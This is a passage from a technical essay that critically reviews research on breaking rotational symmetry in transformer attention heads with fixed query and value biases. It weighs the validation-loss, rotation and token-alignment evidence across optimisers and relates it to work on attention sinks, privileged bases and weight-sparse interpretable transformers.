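In the two-dimensional example, the query $(3, 1)$ and the key $(2, -1)$ have a score of 5. Adding a bias of $(0.5, 0.5)$ to the query changes the score to $5 + 1 - 0.5 = 5.5$. If we rotate the original query and key by 90 degrees but leave the bias fixed, the key becomes $(1, 2)$ and the score is $5 + 0.5 + 1 = 6.5$, so the rotated head no longer computes the same thing as the original.

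Some rotations still make no difference. Rotating $W_Q$ and $W_K$ by $R$ changes the new term from $b_Q^\top W_K x_j$ to $b_Q^\top R\, W_K x_j$. If $W_K$ has full rank, the two terms are equal for all inputs only when $R b_Q = b_Q$. In three dimensions, the surviving rotations are those around the axis through $b_Q$, along with some reflections. In 64 dimensions, they form the group $O(63)$, which has $63 \times 62 / 2 = 1{,}953$ dimensions. A single fixed bias therefore breaks only 63 of the 2,016 dimensions of rotation. If we also allow stretches and shears, it breaks 64 of 4,096 dimensions.

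Silverstein and colleagues recognise that a single bias direction leaves an $O(63)$ symmetry intact, so they redraw the biases to break that remaining symmetry. Each new bias rules out more rotations, and after 64 independent draws only the identity leaves the loss unchanged on every batch.

But training on many batches also averages over the biases, and the average loss can be more symmetric than the loss on any one batch. The following results are deductions from the definitions of the biases, not experimental findings. Let $L(W; b)$ be the loss with weights $W$ and bias $b$. Rotating the weights and the bias together changes nothing, so

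$$L(RW; b) = L(W; R^\top b) .$$

If $R^\top b$ has the same distribution as $b$, the rotation preserves the average loss. For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the two distributions are the same only when $R\mu = \mu$ and $R \Sigma R^\top = \Sigma$.

The 64 components of the query bias all have different standard deviations, so the second condition allows only sign flips, and the first condition rules those out because every mean is positive. The query bias therefore breaks the query-key symmetry completely, even on average. But rotations along 1,953 of the symmetry's dimensions leave the mean bias unchanged, so they affect the average loss only through differences in variance. The variances range from 0.0025 to 0.0225, and I expect the effect to be weak.

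A value bias with mean zero and equal spread in every direction satisfies both conditions for every rotation. Any single batch breaks the symmetry, but it still holds for the average loss. The pushes along the orbit from different batches cancel on average, so they don't favour any basis. At inference this bias is zero, and the value-output side of the head has all its usual redundancy.

The next table gives the number of dimensions of rotation that still make no difference, out of 2,016 on each side of the head.

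| Bias | Loss on one batch | Average training loss | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query, mean 0.5, unequal spread | 1,953 | 0 | 1,953 |
| Value, mean 0, equal spread | 1,953 | 2,016 | 2,016 |
| Value, mean 0.5, equal spread | 1,953 | 1,953 | 1,953 |

Oddly, the zero-mean value bias does break the part of the redundancy that isn't rotation. Let $\sigma$ be its standard deviation and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to a constant vector added to the layer's output. For small $\sigma$, the average loss is approximately

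$$L + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\, \text{tr}\!\left( W_O^\top H\, W_O \right) .$$

Replacing $W_O$ by $W_O R^\top$ leaves the second term unchanged, but a stretch or a shear generally changes it. When $H$ is positive, the noise penalises large output weights, particularly in directions to which the loss is sensitive. This regularisation could change the result of training for reasons unrelated to rotation.

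### Validation losses

The symmetric models are the 124-million-parameter GPT-2s from the previous section, with no biases on queries, keys or values. Silverstein and colleagues trained the symmetry-broken models on the same amount of text, 500 million tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They redrew the biases for each of the roughly 122,000 batches. The table shows results from the better of two random seeds, and its symmetry-broken models use a zero-mean value bias.

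| Optimiser | Symmetric | Broken | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECD | 3.93 | 3.35 | −0.58 |
| SGD with momentum | 3.84 | 3.67 | −0.17 |
| SOAP | 3.49 | 3.33 | −0.16 |
| AdamW | 3.38 | 3.53 | +0.15 |

(The paper's main text gives 4.49 for symmetric SOAP, but its tables have 3.49.)

The three optimisers that at least approximately respect rotations improved, while AdamW, which doesn't, got worse. Silverstein and colleagues regard this as support for their explanation. The result fits, but the explanation predicts only that AdamW should have little to gain, not that it should get worse.

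The evidence is strongest for ECD. With a value mean of 0.5, its loss fell by 0.41 to 0.57 for each of the four seeds that Silverstein and colleagues tried. The average fell from 3.88 to 3.39, which means that the model gives the correct next token a probability about 1.6 times higher on (geometric) average. The symmetric losses had a standard deviation of only 0.07 across seeds, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

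For SOAP and SGD, the differences between seeds are not so small compared with the gains. One SOAP seed reached 3.33 with the biases. The other reached only 3.40, a gain of 0.09. Silverstein and colleagues also chose the spread of the value bias separately for each optimiser from two candidates, so the models with broken symmetry were tuned slightly more than the symmetric ones.

For one seed, they also report runs with the query bias alone:

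| Optimiser | Symmetric | Query bias only | Both, value mean 0 | Both, value mean 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECD | 3.93 | 3.75 | 3.36 | 3.37 |
| SGD with momentum | 3.85 | 3.97 | 3.67 | 3.66 |
| SOAP | 3.49 | 3.52 | 3.40 | 3.39 |
| AdamW | 3.38 | 3.35 | 3.53 | 3.74 |

These results fit poorly with the idea that a preferred direction helps. The query bias introduces one, but it lowered ECD's loss by only 0.18 and made SGD and SOAP slightly worse. Adding the zero-mean value bias lowered ECD's loss by another 0.39, although this bias has no preferred direction and leaves the average loss as symmetric under value-output rotations as before. Giving the value bias a nonzero mean, and so a preferred direction, made almost no further difference for these three optimisers but made AdamW much worse.

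Silverstein and colleagues could reply that their argument concerns angular momentum, which is conserved only if the symmetry holds on every batch. The zero-mean value bias does prevent conservation, but so do the random turns from ECD's chaos parameter, which had no significant effect. The comparison is imperfect because, by their account, the turns also add unwanted rotation. They report no run with the value bias alone, which would have helped to separate the possibilities.

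### The choice of activation function

All the models so far used PReLU in their MLP layers. This function leaves positive inputs unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a learned slope. GPT-2 normally uses GELU, a smooth function with no learned parameters. Silverstein and colleagues repeated the ECD experiment with GELU for three of the seeds.

| Seed | PReLU, symmetric | PReLU, broken | GELU, symmetric | GELU, best broken |
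|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 3.93 | 3.37 | 3.185 | 3.137 |
| 83 | 3.82 | 3.40 | 3.141 | 3.128 |
| 789 | 3.81 | 3.40 | 3.176 | 3.152 |

With GELU, the average gain is 0.03, compared with 0.49 for PReLU. Even 0.03 probably overstates the effect, because each number in the last column is the best of two or three broken configurations, while each symmetric number comes from a single run. If biases had no effect, the best of three runs would still usually beat a single run. The three symmetric runs also differ from each other by up to 0.044.

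The symmetric GELU models average a loss of 3.17, lower than any of the PReLU models with random biases, whatever the optimiser. Changing the activation function therefore helped ECD more than breaking the symmetry did.

The activation function doesn't affect the rotational symmetry inside attention heads. GELU and PReLU models have the same 580,608 dimensions of rotation and, in theory, the same number of conserved quantities. If this symmetry were a serious obstacle for ECD, breaking it should help GELU models too. Silverstein and colleagues suggest that GELU may already capture much of the relevant structure, but they don't explain how it could have the same effect as breaking attention symmetry. It seems more likely to me that something about the PReLU models made them hard for ECD to train, and that the biases happened to help.

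The pattern across optimisers also disappears. For one seed with GELU, the biases changed the loss by −0.026 for Adam, −0.025 for ECD, +0.001 for SOAP and +0.011 for SGD. Adam improved about as much as ECD, although it was not expected to benefit.

### Learned biases

Silverstein and colleagues also tried trainable biases, with starting values drawn around 0.5 as before. A learned bias can rotate along with the weights, so the loss has its full symmetry again. The table compares the results with the one-seed runs above, using a mean of 0.5 for the random value bias.

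| Optimiser | No biases | Random biases | Learned biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECD | 3.93 | 3.37 | 3.36 |
| SGD with momentum | 3.85 | 3.66 | 3.30 |
| SOAP | 3.49 | 3.39 | 3.38 |
| AdamW | 3.38 | 3.74 | 3.00 |

Learned biases worked as well as random ones for ECD and SOAP, and much better for SGD and AdamW. AdamW with learned biases reached a loss of 3.00, the lowest in the paper. Silverstein and colleagues recommend learned biases with Adam to anyone who mainly cares about validation loss.

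The ECD result counts most against the symmetry explanation. With learned biases, the weights can exchange angular momentum with the biases, but the total for each head is still conserved. The model has as many conserved quantities as before, so ECD should mix just as badly, but it improved by 0.57.

Silverstein and colleagues accept that where learned and random biases do equally well, the main benefit may come from having biases at all rather than from their randomness. They still see a role for broken symmetry because ECD did better with random biases on one of their puzzle scores. They also suggest that a learned bias can turn with the model during training, which would weaken any symmetry breaking. That may be true, but if weaker symmetry breaking gives the same loss, symmetry breaking is probably not what lowers it.

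I'd be a little cautious about comparing the columns, because the runs may differ in more than their biases. The learned-bias models' puzzle scores are all multiples of 1/14, like the GELU models' scores, whereas the other PReLU models' scores are multiples of 1/24. Silverstein and colleagues evidently evaluated the two groups differently, and they might have trained them differently too. If the learned-bias models used GELU, the comparison would be unfair to the other columns. ECD's loss of 3.36 is evidence against this, since it is close to the losses of the other biased PReLU models and well above those of the GELU models.

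A query bias might help because it lets a head favour certain tokens regardless of which token is attending, rather than because it breaks a symmetry. A fixed bias can do this too, since at inference a fixed nonzero query bias $b_Q$ gives the head the same range of functions as a learned one. Suppose a head has a learned query bias $b'$ that isn't zero. We can choose an invertible matrix $S$ with $S b' = b_Q$, replace $W_Q$ by $S W_Q$ and $W_K$ by $S^{-\top} W_K$, and get a head with the fixed bias $b_Q$ that computes exactly the same scores. This uses 64 dimensions of the weights that were redundant before.

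The original GPT-2 uses its learned query biases. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) studied the tendency of heads to put much of their attention on the first token, whatever that token is. In the 124-million-parameter model, tokens in the second half of a text gave the first token an average weight of 0.563 in layers 4 to 11. Setting all query biases to zero reduced this to 0.251. The biases have this effect because the first MLP layer gives the first position's vector a few very large coordinates, which the key weights map to a direction close to the query bias. The term $b_Q^\top W_K x_j$ is then much larger for the first token than for any other.

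But Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that models without query biases also develop this behaviour, so a head doesn't strictly need one. For example, GPT-2's LayerNorm adds a learned vector $\beta$ to its output, so the head's queries already contain a constant part $W_Q \beta$. Silverstein and colleagues report a parameter count of 124,119,552, which is consistent with their models having such vectors. If they do, a separate bias would make this kind of attention easier to learn, but it would be possible without one.

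This can't be the full explanation, because the query bias alone gave ECD only a third of its improvement. The value bias gave the rest, and its contribution is harder to explain, because a learned output bias could have the same effect. The value bias does change the gradients of $W_O$, and the random version adds noise. Either might matter for an optimiser that is performing poorly, but nobody has tested this.

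### Did the biases recover wasted motion?

Silverstein and colleagues also measured rotation directly. At three points in ECD training, they calculated what fraction of each head's velocity went into rotating the query and key weights together, or the value and output weights together.

| Model | Weights | 100M tokens | 250M tokens | 500M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | query-key | 0.13% | 0.26% | 0.39% |
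| Symmetric | value-output | 10.9% | 12.8% | 13.9% |
| Broken | query-key | 5.51% | 5.02% | 5.19% |
| Broken | value-output | 11.8% | 13.6% | 14.8% |

They conclude that breaking the symmetry lets training make useful progress with updates that would otherwise only rotate the weights. They also note that the value-output side has more rotation and that the value bias brings the larger improvement.

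As with the random velocity in the previous section, 13.9% rotation still leaves 99% of the speed for everything else. Recovering all the wasted motion would make the value and output weights move about 1% faster in useful directions. Very roughly, this is like training on 505 million tokens instead of 500 million, which can't explain an improvement of 0.5 in the loss. There was practically nothing to recover on the query-key side, where the symmetric models had less than 0.4% rotation.

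The biases also didn't reduce the rotation. At 500 million tokens, the models with broken symmetry had slightly more rotation on the value-output side and 13 times as much on the query-key side.

One could reply that rotation in a broken model is no longer a waste, because it now changes what the head computes. This is a fair point, and it means that the higher percentages don't count against the protocol. Guerrero's proof that the gradient is perpendicular to the orbit assumes an invariant loss, so it no longer applies on a batch with a bias. We can even work out which way the gradient turns the head. Let $c$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector $W_K^\top b_Q$. The key weights then receive the additional gradient $b_Q c^\top$. In the simple version of the dynamics with constant mass and no friction, the angular momentum $J$ of the queries and keys, which used to stay constant,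 now changes at a rate proportional to

$$-\left( b_Q\, c^\top W_K^\top - W_K c\, b_Q^\top \right) .$$

This describes a rotation in the plane containing $b_Q$ and $W_K c$. It moves the head relative to the bias, which can lower the loss. We should therefore expect the jump from 0.39% to 5.19% if ECD uses the query bias.

But motion that changes the function doesn't necessarily improve it. The reply also doesn't help much on the value-output side, where the protocol seemed to help most. With a zero-mean bias, none of the 2,016 dimensions of value-output rotation changes the average loss, and with a mean of 0.5, only 63 do.

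The measurements also raise doubts about the conservation argument. If angular momentum were conserved, its ratio to the total momentum should have shrunk as the loss fell. Instead, in models without symmetry breaking, the ratio grew by 190% for queries and keys and by 114% for values and outputs between 100 and 500 million tokens. Silverstein and colleagues attribute the growth to numerical errors, but whatever the cause, the quantities that were supposed to confine ECD were not constant in these runs.

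I'm not sure that the value-output figures measure rotation. The two sides of a head have the same rotational symmetry, and ECD starts with zero angular momentum on both, so it's strange that one has 36 times as much rotation as the other. The 13.9% figure is close to the 14.3% we would get for a velocity in a random direction. A mistake in the calculation could produce something similar. For instance, the gradient turns the value and output weights by opposite amounts, which cancel in the correct formula but would add if one had the wrong sign.

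The paper's printed formula for queries and keys is wrong. It multiplies the velocity of the query weights by the key weights, and the velocity of the key weights by the query weights. Angular momentum pairs each velocity with its own weights, as Silverstein and colleagues correctly do in the main text. The error may be only a misprint, since the low query-key figures for symmetric models suggest that the code for queries and keys is right.

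Their code is public, so others could check this and rerun the comparison with more seeds. Silverstein and colleagues posted the paper on 29 January 2026, and no revised version or independent replication seems to have appeared. François and Ravera responded within weeks with a theoretical alternative but no experiments.

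## Does breaking the symmetry make heads easier to interpret?

A fixed query bias gives each attention head one direction that we know in advance and can read through the head's key weights. Silverstein and colleagues found that heads use it to sort tokens into recognisable groups, at least in models trained with ECD. But this is one direction out of 64, and nobody has tested what it does for the model. Models without a bias also seem to have a similar direction, which we can find with a small sample of text. Weight-sparse training makes every axis of head space matter and has produced stronger evidence, but it requires an enormous amount of computing power.

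### How a fixed bias sorts tokens

The query bias adds $b_Q^\top k_j$ to the score of a token with key $k_j$, whatever the query. After the usual division by $\sqrt{d_h}$ and the exponential in the softmax, this multiplies the token's attention, before normalisation, by

$$\exp\left(\frac{b_Q^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right).$$

If the key weights map a class of tokens to keys that point along the bias, the head attends more to those tokens from every position in the text, and less to tokens whose keys point the other way.

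In the models of Silverstein and colleagues, the mean bias has length 4, so the exponent is half the length of the key times the cosine of the angle between the key and the bias. They call this cosine the token's alignment. In one first-layer head, "Considering" had an alignment of 0.936 and the word fragment "oll" had $-0.881$. Suppose a text contains these two tokens and a third with an alignment of zero, and that the head would otherwise attend to all three equally. The table shows how the bias divides the attention if all three keys have the same length. (The lengths are made up.)

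| Token | Alignment | Keys of length 1 | Keys of length 4 | Keys of length 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Considering" | 0.936 | 49% | 85% | 98% |
| Neutral token | 0 | 31% | 13% | 2% |
| "oll" | −0.881 | 20% | 2% | 0.1% |

For keys of length 4, the factors are $e^{1.87} = 6.5$ for "Considering" and $e^{-1.76} = 0.17$ for "oll". A query that matches "oll" well enough can still offset its small factor.

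The same alignments can therefore mean a mild or near-total preference, depending on the keys' lengths, and Silverstein and colleagues report only the alignments.

### Which tokens the heads favour

They computed the alignment of all 50,304 vocabulary tokens in each of a model's 144 heads. The mean top alignment was 0.73 in ECD models with PReLU activations and both biases, compared with 0.488 in symmetric models. If keys pointed in random directions, the highest of 50,304 alignments would be around 0.58 by the approximation that Silverstein and colleagues use, $\sqrt{2 \ln 50{,}304 / 64}$. A more exact calculation gives about 0.50. In the PReLU models with both biases, 97% of heads had a top alignment above 0.58. With GELU activations, the mean was 0.71 and 88% of heads were above 0.58.

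The symmetric models are a good control for chance. They have no bias along the diagonal of head space, so nothing makes ECD favour that direction, and their 0.488 is what an arbitrary direction gives. The gap between 0.488 and 0.73 is strong evidence that training with ECD adapts the key weights to the bias.

Other optimisers didn't all do this. In one seed with GELU, the mean top alignment was 0.66 for Adam, 0.48 for SGD with momentum and 0.28 for SOAP. But a low value doesn't prove that the bias has no effect on a head's attention. The softmax cancels anything that all tokens' scores have in common, so even if every key points away from the bias, the tokens whose keys point away least still gain attention.

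Silverstein and colleagues examined which kinds of tokens the heads favour by taking the 15 most aligned and the 15 least aligned tokens in each head, which gave 2,160 of each per model. They sorted these tokens into preset categories and gave each category an enrichment score, the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between its frequency among the most aligned tokens and its frequency among the least aligned. A score of 3 means the category is eight times as common among the most aligned tokens. The table covers 12 ECD models.

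| Category | 4 PReLU models | 8 GELU models | Models with a positive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence starters | 1.97 to 4.49 | 1.57 to 3.58 | 12 |
| Question words | 3.19 to 4.90 | −0.29 to 5.31 | 11 |
| Punctuation | 0.12 to 2.26 | −1.43 to 0.72 | 8 |
| Function words | 0.42 to 2.73 | −2.32 to 0.95 | 6 |
| Encoding noise | −1.49 to −0.62 | −2.43 to 0.14 | 1 |

Sentence starters were enhanced in all 12 models, and encoding noise (fragments of broken characters and web code) was suppressed in 11. Silverstein and colleagues report p-values of 0.003 or less for these two patterns and for question words. Their test assumes the models are independent, but the eight GELU models come from only three random seeds. Still, the sentence-starter pattern is hard to explain by chance, since the scores are large and all have the same sign. The categories matched across the four PReLU models even though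 the models' most aligned tokens did not overlap.

The individual heads are easy to describe. In the head from the example, the top ten tokens also include "Given", "Born", "Overall", "Disclaimer", "Currently" and "Posted", while the bottom ten are fragments such as "oj", "rim", "arn" and "ux". The head can be described simply as ranking capitalised whole words above fragments. Silverstein and colleagues instead describe the top group as sentence-initial words that signal logical structure, which fits "Given" and "Assuming" but hardly "Born" or "Posted". In one first-layer head of a GELU model, seven of the ten most aligned tokens were punctuation marks, and the bottom group included "usercontent" and "cloneembed".

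The head may suppress noise as a side effect. Tokens like "cloneembed" are probably so rare in educational web pages that ignoring them barely lowers the loss. If the head raises common tokens, rare ones could end up at the other end even if this doesn't help the model.

### The logic puzzles

Silverstein and colleagues also tested whether the biases improve reasoning. They used 14 short puzzles that involved continuing a sequence, recalling a fact from the text, drawing a simple inference or copying. For example, the correct continuation of "X, Y, Z, A," was "B". They counted an answer as correct if the expected token was among the model's five most likely predictions.

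| Activation | Seed | Symmetric | With biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReLU | 42 | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| PReLU | 83 | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| PReLU | 123 | 70.8% | 62.5% |
| PReLU | 789 | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| GELU | 42 | 71.4% | 71.4%, 78.6% |
| GELU | 83 | 78.6% | 78.6%, 85.7%, 71.4% |
| GELU | 789 | 64.3% | 78.6%, 85.7%, 78.6% |

On average, the 12 models with biases did 4.76 points better than their symmetric counterparts, with a standard deviation of 8.79. Silverstein and colleagues say this difference is not statistically significant. For the GELU models, one puzzle is worth 7.1 points.

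Almost all of the average gain comes from the last row, where three models are compared with the same weak symmetric baseline. The other nine models gained 0.8 points on average. The loss on the puzzles, a finer measure than the number solved, also got worse in five of the eight GELU models.

With other optimisers, the biases often hurt performance. In one seed with PReLU, a zero-mean value bias lowered AdamW's score from 75% to 58%, and a value bias with a mean of 0.5 lowered it to 25%. The same biases lowered the score for SGD with momentum from 71% to 33% and 58%, respectively. The lowest puzzle loss that Silverstein and colleagues report for any model, 2.64, came from Adam with learned biases that started at zero.

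They then looked for a property that distinguishes the models that benefited. The strength of alignment correlated only weakly with the change in puzzle score (0.23). Punctuation enrichment correlated much more strongly, at 0.72 over 11 GELU models (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.92). Eight of these are the ECD models in the table, and the other three used Adam, SGD and SOAP. Silverstein and colleagues take this as a sign that the biases help reasoning when the model uses them to enhance useful tokens.

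This is weak evidence, because the published scores allow other calculations that point elsewhere:

- Among the eight ECD models with GELU, the correlation is 0.76. Without the three models from seed 789, it is 0.44.
- The four PReLU models have a correlation of 0.80 on their own. But they enhance punctuation more than the GELU models and gained less, so the correlation for all 12 ECD models together is only 0.22.
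- For sentence starters, the most consistently enhanced category, the correlation in the same eight GELU models is $-0.68$. By the same reasoning, favouring sentence starters would harm a model.

With five categories and so few models, at least one fairly high correlation is likely to turn up by chance. Punctuation may matter for these puzzles, many of which are lists separated by commas or full stops, but testing this would require new models.

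### What the bias leaves unread

The bias fixes only one direction, so coordinates in the other 63 dimensions of the query-key space remain as arbitrary as before. Most explanations of attention heads are about preferences that depend on the query, which a fixed bias can't represent.

The analysis has other limits. Claude Code, an AI coding agent, proposed the token categories and the puzzles, following detailed instructions from Silverstein and colleagues. Choosing the categories in advance makes it harder to find patterns that aren't there, but the analysis would miss a head that favours tokens outside those categories, such as place names.

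The alignments also use bare token embeddings, which are close to the first layer's input apart from the position vectors and normalisation. Later layers receive the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers, so a token's real key may point in a quite different direction. In seed 123, noise had an enrichment of $-4.20$ in the first layer and $+2.32$ in layer 6. The later heads may favour noise, or the embeddings may be a poor stand-in for those heads' inputs. Silverstein and colleagues leave the full residual stream to future work.

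We also don't know how much the bias contributes to a head's overall preferences. If $\bar{x}$ is the average input to the head, the average query is $W_Q \bar{x} + b_Q$. The $W_Q \bar{x}$ term also raises or lowers tokens' attention scores regardless of the query, and it could reinforce the bias or cancel it.

An intervention would help settle this. Ran-Milo and colleagues set GPT-2's learned query biases to zero, and attention to the first token fell by more than half. Silverstein and colleagues report no such experiment, so we don't know whether removing the bias from a head that favours sentence starters would change its attention much or make the model worse at predicting text.

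### Do symmetric models have the same direction?

A head without a bias still has an average query. If we write each query as $q_i = \bar{q} + r_i$, where $\bar{q}$ is the average over a sample of text, the score becomes

$$q_i^\top k_j = \bar{q}^\top k_j + r_i^\top k_j .$$

The first term has the same form as the one from the bias. A change of basis doesn't affect it, because the vector $W_K^\top \bar{q}$ in the residual stream is invariant. So a symmetric head can favour the same class of tokens for every query, and we can look for that class without choosing a basis.

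This direction matters in large models. In *Q-Filters*, Godey, Devoto and colleagues (2025) computed the singular vectors of each head's queries in Llama models. In every head they tested, the queries had a clearly nonzero average along the first singular vector and an average close to zero along the others. Projecting a key onto the first vector therefore estimates the average score that the token will receive from later queries. The direction hardly depended on which texts they used to find it.

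Godey and colleagues used this direction to save memory during text generation by discarding the keys and values with the lowest projections onto it. With 31 of every 32 discarded, a model could still find a fact hidden in a long text 99% of the time. This is also an intervention, and it suggests that the direction identifies tokens the head can do without. Unlike Silverstein and colleagues, Godey and colleagues did not examine whether the favoured tokens form recognisable classes.

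Kamath and colleagues did find such classes in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. When they split attention scores into pairs of features, a constant term on the query side interacted with features for names in some heads, so those heads tend to attend to names whatever the query. Other heads similarly tended to attend to correct answers in multiple-choice questions. To test the features on the key side, Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" features on the right option and added them to a wrong one, which changed the model's choice. They didn't remove the constant term, so its effect is less certain.

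We can't tell whether symmetric models have an equivalent direction from their mean top alignment of 0.488, because that figure measures alignment with the diagonal, which is arbitrary in those models. A fairer comparison would check which tokens align with each symmetric head's average query. Repeating Silverstein and colleagues' enrichment analysis this way wouldn't require training new models.

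For interpretation, a fixed bias is thus mainly a convenience, because we know the direction before training and need no text to find it. With learned biases, we can read $b_Q$ from the checkpoint and compute $W_K^\top b_Q$, which is also invariant. Ran-Milo and colleagues did essentially this with GPT-2, and it requires no symmetry breaking.

Some query-dependent structure is readable in ordinary models too. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* studies heads in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B that pick out list items in a requested category, such as fruits. In a low-dimensional subspace of head space, the keys form a separate cluster for each category, and each query aligns with the keys of its own category. Interventions in this subspace moved much but not all of the attention, so the heads must also use other features.

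### Preferred axes in the residual stream

The residual stream of a trained transformer can have preferred axes. Around 2022, Tim Dettmers reported that a few residual stream coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. In 2023, Elhage and colleagues used kurtosis to detect such axes. For a vector whose coordinates average zero, kurtosis is the mean of their fourth powers divided by the square of their mean square. If features point in random directions, the coordinates should look normally distributed and the kurtosis should be about 3. In a vector of 1,280 coordinates, a single coordinate 20 times the typical size raises it to about 74.

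In their model, the kurtosis was far above 3. When they randomly rotated the same vectors, the kurtosis was almost exactly 3, so the high kurtosis was specific to the original axes.

They then trained two models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers:

- In the first, all layers shared one rotation. The residual stream had a kurtosis of about 3, but the vectors had heavy tails again after they were rotated into the basis in which the layers compute.
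- In the second, every read from the stream and every write to it had its own rotation. The heavy tails almost disappeared, even in the bases used by the layers.

Both models predicted text as well as the original. The preferred axes were therefore an unnecessary by-product of training, and they became strong only when all the layers used the same basis.

Later experiments support their suspicion that Adam was the cause. *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* reports on a 12-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. With Adam, the excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100. With SGD and momentum, it stayed near zero, although SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) finds that Shampoo and SOAP, which don't work along the fixed coordinate axes, are also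 less prone to such outliers. Adam also produced more outliers than SGD in a simple image classifier, so the effect isn't specific to transformers. *S2D* (February 2026), which proposes a method for making models easier to compress, cites several lines of evidence that the extreme values are mostly artefacts of the optimiser.

A preferred axis doesn't have to represent a concept. In GPT-2, the very large values that attract attention to the first token lie on three coordinates. When Ran-Milo and colleagues set the key weights that read these coordinates to zero, attention to the first token fell from 0.563 to 0.367. Doing the same for three random coordinates had no effect. The original three coordinates help direct attention, but they reveal little about what the model has learned.

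Elhage and colleagues measured kurtosis, but not for queries, keys or values. Even if Adam favours some axes of head space, large values on an axis would not make that axis interpretable.

### Weight-sparse transformers

A more direct way to get readable axes is to force each one to have few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) used Python code to train GPT-2-style models in which almost all weights are zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Most of the models have 8 layers, a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions and small, 16-dimensional heads.

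Training starts with ordinary dense matrices. After every AdamW step, the procedure keeps only the largest entries of each matrix and sets the rest to zero. Over the first half of training, it gradually lowers the number it keeps. A second restriction, AbsTopK, applies to activations. At each point in the network, including the queries, keys and values separately, it usually keeps the quarter of the coordinates with the largest absolute values and sets the others to zero.

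Both restrictions break the rotational symmetry. Rotating a sparse matrix fills in its zeros. For example, the rows $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ have two nonzero entries, but four after a 45-degree rotation. AbsTopK breaks the symmetry even without the limit on weights. If we keep only the larger coordinate of the query $(3, 1)$, we get $(3, 0)$. If we first rotate the query by 45 degrees, keep the larger coordinate and rotate back, we get $(2, 2)$. In general, the only changes of basis that AbsTopK allows inside a head are reordering the coordinates, flipping their signs and scaling them all equally, so unlike a single bias, it fixes every axis.

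To test whether this made the models easier to understand, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations of a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of channels and neurons, called a circuit, that could still do the task with everything else fixed at its average value. At the same pretraining loss, circuits in sparse models had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task.

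Part of the sixteenfold difference could come from the redundancy. In a dense head, a computation that needs one direction is usually spread over many coordinates, so a search that removes coordinates one at a time will find a large circuit. Converting the dense heads to a canonical form before the search would show how much of the difference remains.

The circuit for closing strings shows how readable individual channels can become. After an opening quotation mark in a function call, the model has to close the string with the same kind of mark:

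1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. In a later attention layer, one head reads the first signal into a single key channel and the second into a single value channel.
3. At the end of the string, the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type, which determines the prediction.

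The full circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Its two neurons and two attention channels have a total of only 41 connections to the rest of the model, so a researcher might have found the circuit by following the weights, without knowing the task.

The query in this circuit is nearly constant, so the head works much like one with a query bias and attends to opening quotation marks whatever the current token is. To test this, Gao and colleagues replaced the query channel with a constant on all the training text. This raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, while setting the channel to zero raised it by 0.000147. A constant therefore reproduces most of what this channel does, but not all of it.

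Another circuit determines whether the model closes one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text and uses the result to measure nesting depth. The average shrinks as the text gets longer, so one would expect the model to fail on long nested lists, and it does. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits they studied by hand for their apparent simplicity, and each took a researcher about a day. The other two circuits are less tidy. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and they doubt that anyone could trace it without data from the task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026) is a broader test that examines single weights. It finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones can be explained individually,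 which is not the case in dense models.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Graphics processors are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on its matrix units and only about 60 trillion on everything else. Making a model of fixed size sparser also worsens its predictions. Widening a model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both its predictions and its interpretability, but Gao and colleagues have not scaled past tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They do not expect sparse models ever to match the most capable dense ones.

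They therefore also tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, along with learned maps, called bridges, that translate each model's activations into the other's at every layer. When they switched the sparse model's channel for quotation mark type from double to single and carried the change across the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. The method worked less well with a channel that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon.

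## Can the redundancy be removed instead of broken?

We can remove the redundancy, at least in standard attention, by fixing one 64 by 64 block of a head's key weights and one of its value weights to the identity matrix. No change of basis is then possible, and almost every head still has an equivalent in this form. Fixing these blocks saves some computation but doesn't seem to improve training. Guerrero and Shirodkar report much larger gains from constraining the weights or changing the optimiser, but their control experiments make it doubtful that those gains come from removing the redundancy.

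### Training the products directly

The redundancy exists because models store the factors of the QK and OV matrices. François and Ravera consider training the two matrices directly, which leaves nothing to rotate. But the factors also limit the rank of a GPT-2 head's QK matrix to 64. Without this limit, we get a different and much larger kind of head, in which each score takes 768 multiplications instead of 64. To keep the limit, we have to bring the matrix back to rank 64 after every update, for example by discarding its smallest singular values, which takes a lot of computation for a matrix of this size.

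Training would also behave differently, even at the same rank. Let $Z$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the QK matrix. A small gradient step on the matrix itself changes it by $-\eta Z$, but a step on the factors changes it by

$$-\eta \left( W_Q^\top W_Q\, Z + Z\, W_K^\top W_K \right),$$

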